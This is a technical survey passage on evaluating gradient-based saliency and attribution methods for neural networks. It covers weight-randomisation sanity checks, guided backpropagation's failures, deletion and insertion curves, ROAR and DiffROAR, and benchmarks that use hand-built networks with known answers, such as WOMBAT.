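*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. For masking, this means the model must have seen masked text. The requirement avoids having to decide which inputs are realistic, but it depends on knowing how the model was trained. The paper separately rejects gradients because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, smaller than the ones people make.

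### Evidence from language-model prompts

Researchers mostly test gradient attributions on current language models by altering the prompt and recording how the output changes. *ICE* (2026) compared gradients with attention weights on seven models in six languages. Gradients had the higher faithfulness score for LFM2 in French, 73.4% against 59.6%. For Qwen in German, attention scored slightly higher, 82.7% against 80.4%. In every language, the results depended on how the researchers altered the text. A claim that gradients are faithful for prompts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the prompt was altered.

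*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method can score better simply because the altered prompt retains more information, and proposes tests that keep the amount constant. Under these tests, some methods identified a few words that were enough to preserve the output, others found evidence spread widely over the prompt, and some gave high scores to nearly everything. The paper's method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention weights at each step of generating the answer. It differentiates the logit of the next token, so any shift common to all logits can affect its scores.

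Language models also reintroduce indirect effects, because their earlier output becomes part of their input. A sentence in the prompt can influence the final answer directly or through the intermediate steps the model generates. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces both routes with a graph-based method called CAGE. The tests used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on two question-answering data sets and deleted the highest-scoring sentences first. CAGE beat the same attributions without the graph in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

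These results support using such scores to rank words or sentences by the effect of removing them. They provide weaker support for using the gradient alone to measure causal effect, because the best methods combine it with other information and the tests make large changes to the input.

### Why robust networks have meaningful-looking gradients

Projection changes the explanation without changing the network. Training the network to ignore changes that move an input away from the data has a similar effect. Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradients of moderately robust classifiers resemble scores from diffusion models, and they propose that this is because these classifiers ignore such changes.

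They measure it by adding random noise u to an input and separating out the part u_off that points off the manifold:

ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

A small ρ means the network responds much less to off-manifold noise than to noise in general. As the noise shrinks towards zero, ρ approaches the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. The gradient therefore points along the manifold if and only if the network does not respond to small off-manifold noise.

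For the thermometer network f = x₁, half of the gradient's squared length lies off the data line, so ρ = ½. The average (x₁ + x₂)/2 gives the same outputs on the data, but its gradient, (½, ½), already lies along the line, so ρ = 0.

Ordinary robust training favours the average even though it penalises sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network must have some sensitivity along the data to classify correctly, but can lose the rest without becoming less accurate. In the thermometer example, every mixture a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ fits the data perfectly. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient, a² + (1 − a)², is smallest at a = ½, so training with that penalty selects the average.

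An image can also be divided into the *signal*, the parts that help to identify its class, and the *distractor*, the parts that don't. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier is zero on the distractor. They hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they are confined to the signal.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the account with 18-layer ResNets trained to different degrees of robustness, using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. Networks with little or no robustness training responded more to noise off the manifold than to noise along it. As robustness training increased, the response off the manifold fell while the response along it stayed roughly constant. With still more training for robustness, both responses fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The networks' gradients most resembled the diffusion model's scores at intermediate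 levels of robustness, when the networks had become insensitive to noise off the manifold but not yet to noise along it. Three kinds of robust training gave the same pattern.

A more direct test of the signal and distractor used images of handwritten digits with the letter "A" added, which carried no information about the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

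The evidence is consistent, but Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved that robust training has this effect. Their measure of meaningfulness is also indirect, because it relies on a diffusion model's score. The score points towards more typical images of a class, including their backgrounds, while an ideal classifier's gradient should exclude any background that is a distractor. When backgrounds are informative, as they can be in a data set with many varied classes, the whole image is signal, and even an ideal classifier's gradient needn't pick out the object.

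If the hypothesis is right, a clean gradient map from a robust network gives the derivative accurately and also describes changes that could occur. The noisy map from an ordinary network is just as accurate, and it shows that the network responds to changes that don't occur in photographs. Anyone who has to defend the network against manipulated images needs to know this.

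## Testing an explanation by randomising weights and removing inputs

A correctly computed plain gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, and no test is needed to show this. Most published saliency maps are something else, such as an average of gradients, a gradient multiplied by the input, or a score that some other rule passes back through the layers, so their users need evidence that they still describe the network. Researchers usually test this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and checking whether the map changes, or by removing the highest-scoring inputs and checking whether the output changes.

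### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map looks the same after random numbers replace all of a network's learned weights, the map can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

In the first test, they reset the weights of the layer nearest the output to random values and recomputed the map. They then reset the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. They also reset a single layer while keeping the others. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones.

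They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages. They compared the maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores. For ImageNet they added two measures of visual similarity, one of overall structure and one of edge directions. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four averaged within 0.002 of zero.

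The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces unusually crisp maps, failed, as did its product with Grad-CAM. On a skeletal X-ray, the guided map from a trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map from a network with entirely random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues overstated their result when they reported that the guided maps showed no change however much of the network they randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed. But in their own run, the guided map still did not change when they randomised the last layer, which determines the class.

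With integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation between the original and randomised scores stayed high when their signs were ignored. When the signs were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the visible outline to multiplying by the input, because an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. In MNIST, background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is.

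Those zeros are correct for a black baseline, but a reader may take a digit-shaped map as evidence that the network has learned to read digits.

### Edges

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, so a viewer who expects to see the outline of a dog will be satisfied with either.

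However, a saliency map that looks like an edge map can still be correct. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. Across a uniform patch, the same ReLUs are on everywhere, so every pixel has the same derivative. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the derivative. The correct gradient of this network therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

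### The changed rule in guided backpropagation

Let y be the value entering a ReLU unit and R the derivative of the output with respect to the value leaving it. The two methods pass back different values through the unit:

gradient: R if y > 0, otherwise 0

guided backpropagation: R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation discards every path along which a negative derivative reaches a unit during the backward pass. This breaks the chain rule, so the result is generally not the derivative of the output.

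The two-unit network f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 1) shows the effect at the input (2, 2), where both units are on and the output is 1. The gradient is (2, −2). The second unit lowers the output, so its R is −1, and guided backpropagation replaces this with 0. The scores become (2, −1), which is the gradient of the first unit alone. Raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.2, twice as much as the guided score predicts.

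The guided scores also behave oddly when we negate the output. The gradient of −f is (−2, 2), the negative of the gradient of f. The guided scores for −f are (0, 1), because the rule now discards the first unit and keeps the second.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what the guided maps show instead. They considered a network with one layer of many random filters, followed by random weights for each class. At each small patch of the image, units switch on if their filters point in roughly the same direction as the patch, so the average of those filters resembles the patch.

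The true gradient is the sum of these filters, each multiplied by its class weight. The weights are negative as often as positive, so the sum is close to random noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, leaving a positively weighted average that reconstructs the patch, and the patches together reconstruct the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters the guided map approximates the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

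The number of filters needed depends mainly on their size. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, an error below 0.1 requires an estimated number of filters on the order of 1,000 at most. The reconstruction fails when each hidden unit is connected to the whole image. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise, and even one with 70,000 units on smaller images produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

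Training changes which image patches remain in the guided backpropagation map. The first layer of a trained network responds mostly to edges, so the map is a filtered version of the image with much of the background removed. This filtering barely depends on the class. Using 10,000 images, Nie and colleagues found that the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes was far larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation.

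They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map hardly changed. This is good evidence against the guided map but weaker evidence for the gradient, because tiny perturbations can rearrange a gradient map even when the label stays the same.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a more favourable account of such methods. It interprets their maps as showing the input information that a decision uses, rather than as scores, and notes that they have helped people detect spurious correlations. A map that is nearly the same for every class can't show which information favoured one class over another, though the account may fairly describe how the methods are used in practice. Sarpong and Commey list the modified rule among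 the choices that a paper must report before anyone can interpret its attributions.

### Rules that lose the last layers

Other methods behave like guided backpropagation in this respect. Sixt and colleagues examined methods that pass a "relevance" score back through the network, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Some of these methods, including one of those versions, pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost any starting vector towards the same direction.

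Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one-third to the other. An explanation of the first class starts from (1, 0) and one of the second class from (0, 1). One layer down, the scores are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). Five layers down, they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the two maps are nearly identical. A gradient's matrices also contain negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues state that the gradient doesn't converge in this way.

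They tested the methods on 200 images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network. The most commonly used setting of layer-wise relevance propagation also passes back negative contributions, with less weight, but it still converged. For the methods that converge, the map for the correct class and the map for a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT was the only modified rule they tested that passed. It lets positive and negative scores influence each other on the way back, and when they removed that mixing, it converged like the other modified rules.

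Few people had noticed that some explanations ignore the class. Sixt and colleagues suggest this is because most pictures in the standard data sets contain only one object, so these explanations still highlight the right object.

### What a pass establishes

An explanation can pass the randomisation test and still be worthless. Suppose a method uses the network's weights to seed a random number generator and prints the resulting noise as a map. Any change to the weights produces a completely different map, so the method passes perfectly without describing anything.

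Binder and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They show that uninformative maps easily score well if neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated. They also argue that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, because the lower layers keep their trained weights and channels with large activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. A faithful map should therefore change only partly, so a method whose maps change more isn't necessarily better. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

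Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of tasks. Using simple tasks of their own, they argue that some of the reported failures may come from the data rather than the explanation methods. In images of handwritten digits, for example, all the variation lies in the strokes, so two very different networks might both respond mainly to those pixels. The test with shuffled labels is especially open to this objection, because a network that has memorised the images must still use the strokes to tell them apart.

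These objections weaken the case for using similarity as a score, but they don't justify guided backpropagation. Its maps stay nearly constant when the class or the last layer changes, although the derivatives they appear to show change a great deal. Passing the test is therefore necessary in a limited sense, because a faithful account of the network's response near an input has to change when that response changes. If a map is meant to approximate the gradient, anyone with the weights can compute the true gradient before and after randomisation to see how much the map should change.

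### Deletion and insertion

The other common test keeps the original network and changes its input. To draw a *deletion curve*, one removes the features from highest score to lowest and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An *insertion curve* starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. The output should be the probability of the original class, since a single logit can change without affecting the decision.

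Suppose the output for two features is

f(a, b) = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−5a)) + 0.2b

and the input is (1, 1), where f is about 0.99. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. The table gives the output after one removal or insertion and after two, and the average of these outputs as the area.

| First in the ranking | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
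| a | 0.20, 0 | 0.10 | 0.79, 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| b | 0.79, 0 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Ranking *a* first gives much better results on both curves. But the gradient at (1, 1) is 0.027 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, so ranking by gradient puts *b* first. That order is correct for small changes, but deletion takes *a* from 1 to 0, and most of its effect occurs below 0.5. A low score on this test therefore shows only that the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing inputs.

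The other difficulty is that researchers can't remove pixels without putting something in their place, usually black or a blurred copy of the image, and a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data. If the predicted probability of "dog" falls after they black out the dog's ears, the network may have relied on the ears, or it may be reacting to the hard edges of the patch, and the drop in the deletion curve looks the same either way.

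### Retraining on the masked images

Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to remove this ambiguity in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), takes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest in each training and test image and replaces them with an uninformative value. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Masked images are no longer unusual for this network, so a fall in accuracy must mean that the masking removed useful information.

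The drawback of retraining is that the fall in accuracy is measured on a different network from the one being explained. If we remove x₁ from all the data and retrain the thermometer network f = x₁, the new network learns to use x₂, which always agrees with x₁, and is as accurate as before. Under ROAR, x₁ would then count as unimportant because the task can be learned without it, even though f depends only on x₁.

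Neighbouring pixels are often nearly as redundant as the thermometers, which may help to explain the poor results under ROAR. The plain gradient passes the randomisation tests, but under ROAR it did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Sixt and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly, both worse than random. ROAR therefore doesn't distinguish integrated gradients, which depends on the last layers, from guided backpropagation, which doesn't.

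A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the mask. If a method always kept the top left corner of cat pictures and the top right corner of dog pictures, the new network could classify every image correctly by checking which corner was blank, even if the visible pixels showed only wallpaper.

### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test an assumption that people often make when they read gradient maps. The assumption is that features with larger gradients, ignoring the sign, are more relevant to the network's prediction than features with smaller ones. Testing it requires comparing the two ends of the ranking, so they define

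DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% of pixels − accuracy with the bottom k%

To calculate it, they keep only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network on the results. They train a second network in the same way, keeping the k% with the smallest gradients, and subtract its test accuracy from the first network's. A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels with small gradients were more useful for classification.

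They ran this on four image data sets and averaged the results over five runs. For each data set, they compared networks trained in the standard way with *adversarially robust* networks that were trained on images altered to cause mistakes.

| Data | Network | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and much larger |
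| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | About as good as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard ones. Training against larger perturbations increased DiffROAR on all four data sets. Shah and colleagues got the same results whether they used the gradient of the predicted class's logit or the gradient of the loss. Without retraining, the results were similar but less consistent between architectures.

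The negative values mean that, for standard networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a small set of pixels with the smallest gradients was more useful for classification than an equally small set with the largest.

### BlockMNIST

Nobody knows in advance which pixels matter in real photographs, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a data set in which this is known. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

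Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern left the predictions unchanged on almost every image. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradient for one image also shows where useful features occur in other images, which they call feature leakage. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and mostly did not highlight the pattern, as expected under this hypothesis.

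They also proved a result for a simplified version of the data. Suppose each example is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, matching the label, and all the others are zero. The function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every example correctly. Its gradient is always 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the last five. The gradient therefore separates the positions that can hold the nonzero number from those that can't, but it doesn't show which position holds it in a given example.

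The theorem covers a more general version, with some noise and with blocks of numbers instead of single numbers. It states that for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose loss gradient has the same size on every useful block and is zero elsewhere. This doesn't prove that training always finds that classifier, but in an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, standard training did produce equal gradients on all five useful positions.

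Robust training produced a network whose gradient highlighted only the position with the signal. Shah and colleagues largely leave how it suppresses leakage to future work, but the simplified data suggest one mechanism. In their experiment, an attack could change every number by up to 0.35. Lowering all five useful numbers by that much takes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and flips the predicted label. A network can prevent this by ignoring values between −0.5 and 0.5 and counting only the part of a value that lies outside that range. After the same attack, the first position still contributes 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 and the empty positions contribute nothing, so the predicted label is correct. At the original input, this network's gradient is 1 for the first position and 0 for the other four.

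### Relevant to the task, or to the network

Shah and colleagues test a stronger assumption than faithfulness, if faithfulness means describing what the network computes. In the example with ten numbers, the gradient of the sum is correct at every position. Raising the empty second position by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, the same as raising the first, because the network would count a signal in either place. A map that omitted the response to empty positions would be less faithful to the function.

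Multiplying the gradient by the input shows which of the numbers present produced the output, which the gradient alone does not. The product is 1 for the first position and 0 for the others, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores. The gradient appears to fail here only because it is being used to answer a question about removal.

DiffROAR is an even less direct test of the original network, because it measures how much a new network can learn from the chosen pixels. For the network f = x₁, keeping either thermometer gives the same accuracy, so DiffROAR is zero even though the gradient is exactly right. DiffROAR could also be negative for a correct gradient if the network's response to the most informative pixels had saturated and it responded more steeply to less informative ones.

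Readers usually take a bright area on a saliency map to mean that this part of the picture decided the label, but Shah and colleagues found that this reading did worse than chance for standard networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. The contrast with robust networks fits the evidence from Srinivas and colleagues that moderately robust classifiers stop responding to changes that don't help to identify the class.

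### Optimising the score directly

If deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, it makes sense to train an explanation method to score highly on them. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM, a second network that reads the original network's internal activations and ranks the pixels. During training, they add random noise to Ra-NEM's scores and keep only the k highest-ranked pixels, drawing k at random each time. They replace the other pixels with black, blur or random noise. They then pass the masked image through the original network, whose weights stay fixed, and update Ra-NEM's weights to raise the probability of the original class. Each pixel is either kept or replaced, so the selection has no useful derivative, and the backward pass uses a smooth approximation instead.

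Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. They scored faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve, with missing pixels blurred, minus the area under the deletion curve, with removed pixels set to black. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, RISE 0.422, integrated gradients 0.374 and the plain gradient 0.294. RISE masks the image at random many times and observes the network's output. Ra-NEM did best on three of the four networks but came fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE.

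The scores also depended on what replaced the missing pixels. On one network, ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM's score was 0.466 with black and 0.261 with blur. The three methods in that comparison stayed in the same order, which gives some support to their ranking but little to the size of any single score.

Such a high score shows that the network tends to keep its predicted class when the chosen filler replaces all but the top-ranked pixels, and that removing those pixels tends to change it. This is a useful fact about the original network. But Møller and colleagues note that Ra-NEM's values only rank the pixels and don't reflect how much the output would change. The gap between 0.494 and 0.294 is therefore not evidence that the gradient is wrong about small changes, because Ra-NEM doesn't describe them.

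Even the order in which pixels are ranked may have no single right answer. Suppose pixel c alone gives a probability of 0.5, pixels a and b give nothing separately, and a and b together give 1. The best single pixel is c, but the best pair is a and b, so no ranking can put c first and also have a and b as its top two. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking identifies the best set of every size only if each best set contains the smaller ones, but concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models.

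Ra-NEM also passed a weight randomisation test. The rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation was 0.051, similar to the plain gradient's 0.075. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because Ra-NEM learned to interpret the activations of a trained network. Randomising that network's weights produces activations unlike any in Ra-NEM's training data, so its maps would probably change whether or not they had been faithful before.

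### No winner on every measure

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares gradients and relevance methods on several measures. It also introduces the Routing Game, a method that treats the backward pass as a game between two players, with relevance following the routes they choose. The method's default setting reproduces one of the standard relevance rules. The table gives results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Overlap is the share of the scores that falls inside the object's outline. Pixel flipping is a deletion test over the first 20% of pixels, and noise sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly.

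| Method | Overlap (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Noise sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| Routing Game, default | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

AttnLRP and LRP-γ are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers tuned most of the methods for localisation, which includes overlap, so the other columns don't show each method at its best. When they tuned the Routing Game for deletion tests instead, its pixel flipping score improved from 7.48 to 6.78, but AttnLRP still scored better.

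The plain gradient scores worst on overlap and noise sensitivity, but neither directly measures faithfulness, because a network may depend on the background and its derivative may change sharply between similar inputs.

The default Routing Game shows that stability can be misleading, because a map that hardly responds to anything will look robust. The method was the least sensitive to noise of those in the table, but it also kept the most structure when the researchers randomised all of the transformer's weights, with a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value. The routes that relevance took through the network did change under randomisation, but the resulting maps remained similar, and the researchers accept that the maps fail the randomisation test.

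The choice of test should therefore depend on the claim that accompanies the map. If the claim is that certain pixels are enough for the network to recognise a dog, an insertion test with a stated filler checks it directly. If the claim is about the effect of slight changes, one can make those changes and compare the outputs with the prediction. If the worry is that the map would look the same for any network, randomising the weights takes a few minutes and can settle it. None of these tests compares the scores with a known right answer, which requires a network deliberately made to depend on its inputs in a known way.

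## Testing an explanation against a known answer

An ordinary trained network doesn't come with a list of correct attributions. People can outline the dog in a photograph, but the network may have used the grass. Rerunning the network on a changed input shows only the effect of that change. Even when researchers know the rule behind the labels, as with BlockMNIST, the network may learn a different rule that gives the same labels. If an attribution map then highlights the wrong place, the error could be in the explanation or the network.

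Researchers can remove this doubt in three ways. They can set a network's weights by hand, so that they know its rule. They can cut the connections from part of the input, so that part has exactly zero effect. Or they can plant a signal in the training data and confirm that the network uses it.

### Networks built by hand

The simplest network with a known rule is a logistic regression, and Potyka and colleagues used its weights as the right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs handmade neural networks with synthetic data, so that each pair tests one kind of behaviour. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) uses real molecules and 14 networks, each built to detect one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds. Pattern 12, for example, is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to some other atom.

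Each atom other than hydrogen enters the network as a list of zeros with two 1s, which mark its element and its number of hydrogens. In each layer, an atom receives a message from every neighbour. The message is the product of three numbers, computed from the neighbour, the atom itself and the bond between them, so it is zero unless all three meet the conditions. The network adds up the atom's messages and a constant, then applies a ReLU. A constant of −3 lets the unit count messages, because four messages of 1 give an output of 1 and three give 0.

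After the last layer, the network multiplies each atom's features to get a number pᵢ, which is positive only if atom i completes the motif. Matuszek and colleagues tried two ways of turning these numbers into one output:

r₁ = the largest pᵢ

r₂ = ReLU(1 − ∏ᵢ ReLU(1 − pᵢ))

For real molecules, r₂ is 1 if the motif is present and 0 if it isn't. The researchers checked every network on molecules that contained its motif and on more than five million that didn't, including many that resembled it, and found no errors.

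The answer key marks every atom in every copy of the motif. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the 14 networks. The AUROC is how often a motif atom scored higher than a non-motif atom in the same molecule, with ties counting as half, and chance is 0.5. The last three methods were designed for networks that work on graphs.

| Method | Output r₁ | Output r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
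| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

PGExplainer scores a bond from the final activations of the two atoms it joins. Most final activations in these networks are zero, so PGExplainer often can't distinguish a motif bond from any other. GNNExplainer's failure is harder to explain. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 settings on a single molecule containing one of the simplest motifs, and none gave a correct explanation.

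The gradient's main weakness with r₁ comes from the maximum. If a molecule contains two copies of the motif, only one receives any gradient, as with max(x₁, x₂).

With r₂, the gradient is zero for every atom. Saturation, the explanation Matuszek and colleagues give, may be only part of the reason. Suppose one atom has p = 1 and the others have 0. As a function of that atom's p, the output is ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − p)), which equals p between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 above that. Lowering p to 0.9 therefore lowers the output to 0.9, while raising p doesn't change it. At p = 1 the input to the inner ReLU is exactly 0, where ReLU has a kink and software takes its slope to be 0. The zero gradient is a true derivative when p is above 1, but at exactly 1 it comes from this convention and misses the effect of lowering p, which nudging the input both up and down would reveal.

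### Where integrated gradients go wrong

With r₂, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested for 11 of the 14 motifs. The ranking was imperfect in 39 of 7,660 molecules for Pattern 1, 173 of 1,137 for Pattern 4 and 2 of 31 for Pattern 5. Because every weight has a known purpose, Matuszek and colleagues could trace how such errors arise.

Pattern 4 includes a nitrogen with two ethyl groups (two-carbon chains). In one molecule, this nitrogen also has a methyl group, whose single carbon isn't part of the motif. The network has one circuit for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours and another for nitrogens with four, so it detects the motif with or without the methyl. Yet integrated gradients scored the methyl carbon higher than two of the atoms in the motif.

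The baseline is all zeros, so at a fraction α of the way along the path, every 1 in the description of the atoms and bonds becomes α. Each carbon then sends the nitrogen a message of α × α × α, and the unit that detects four carbons has the value

C = ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This is zero until α reaches about 0.909. Beyond that, raising the methyl's carbon entry by a small amount ε raises both its message and C by α²ε. The increase then passes through three more layers to the output.

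The methyl's gradient spikes when α is about 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. The delay after 0.909 probably comes from the next layer, which requires two ethyl groups on the same nitrogen. If that layer's weights follow the same scheme, its value is ReLU(2α⁴C − 1), which becomes positive at about α = 0.964.

In one failure on Pattern 5, a carbon outside the motif scored higher than an NH₂ group inside it. When the researchers kept the rest of the molecule at full strength and scaled this carbon from 0 to 1, the output never changed. The carbon affected the output only when the rest of the molecule was also slightly below full strength.

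### A true derivative of an impossible molecule

The gradients behind the spikes are correct, although Matuszek and colleagues call these scores unfaithful. At α = 0.98, slightly strengthening the methyl carbon raises the output. The network depends on the methyl even when everything else is at full strength. With the methyl at half strength, C is 0.5, so the next unit is ReLU(2 × 0.5 − 1) = 0. The circuit for three carbons is off too, because any positive C suppresses it. The output therefore falls to 0, although it is 1 whether the methyl is at full strength or absent.

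However, no molecule contains half a carbon atom. The spike is a correct derivative, but it describes how the network responds to fractional atoms, so it is a mistake to use it to identify which atoms the network depends on.

A second network for Pattern 12 has six layers instead of one, and most of the extra layers only check that each atom has a neighbour, which is true of any bonded atom. The researchers tested it on a million molecules to confirm that it still detected the motif. Integrated gradients gave a perfect ranking for all 9,999 molecules tested on the original network but for only 7.6% on the new one. The two networks differ on fractional atoms, so this doesn't violate implementation invariance. As with word embeddings, correct outputs on all real inputs don't determine the gradients between those inputs.

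The answer key also depends on the intervention. Matuszek and colleagues built another network from a standard type of layer to detect molecules that contain both a fluorine bonded to another atom and a carbon with a double bond to oxygen. The plain gradient had an AUROC of 0.788 and integrated gradients 0.708. But this network represents oxygen by a list of zeros, the same way it represents a blanked-out atom. Blanking out the oxygen therefore changes nothing, so its correct score under that intervention is zero. The answer key is based on deleting the oxygen from the molecule, which would change the output.

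Matuszek and colleagues advise against using the benchmark to rank methods, because it shows that a failure can happen but not how often it happens in trained networks. *XAI-Units* gives a similar warning about handmade networks. These networks are most useful for finding the cause of a failure, which researchers can then look for elsewhere.

### Cutting off part of the image

Part of the correct attribution for a trained network is also known if some of the input can't affect the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) arranges four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. In the paper's DiFull test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so a class score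 for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three. Any attribution to those three is wrong, whatever the network has learned.

A map's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class. They introduced the test in an earlier paper, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, with two smaller networks. In the later paper, they used seven networks and computed 2,000 attributions per method for each test.

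The plain gradient, the gradient times the input and integrated gradients all scored almost perfectly. They had to, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM often highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. Suppose one channel has an activation of 1 in the top left and bottom right quarters and 0 elsewhere. Its gradient is 0.4 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.1 and multiplies every activation by it, so both quarters score 0.1, although the bottom right has no effect. RISE also assigned importance to disconnected pixels, because its random masks often cover them together with pixels that matter.

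Passing this test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. Guided backpropagation also scored almost perfectly, although its maps hardly depend on the class. Rao and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient, since the test doesn't measure how a method divides the credit within the correct quarter.

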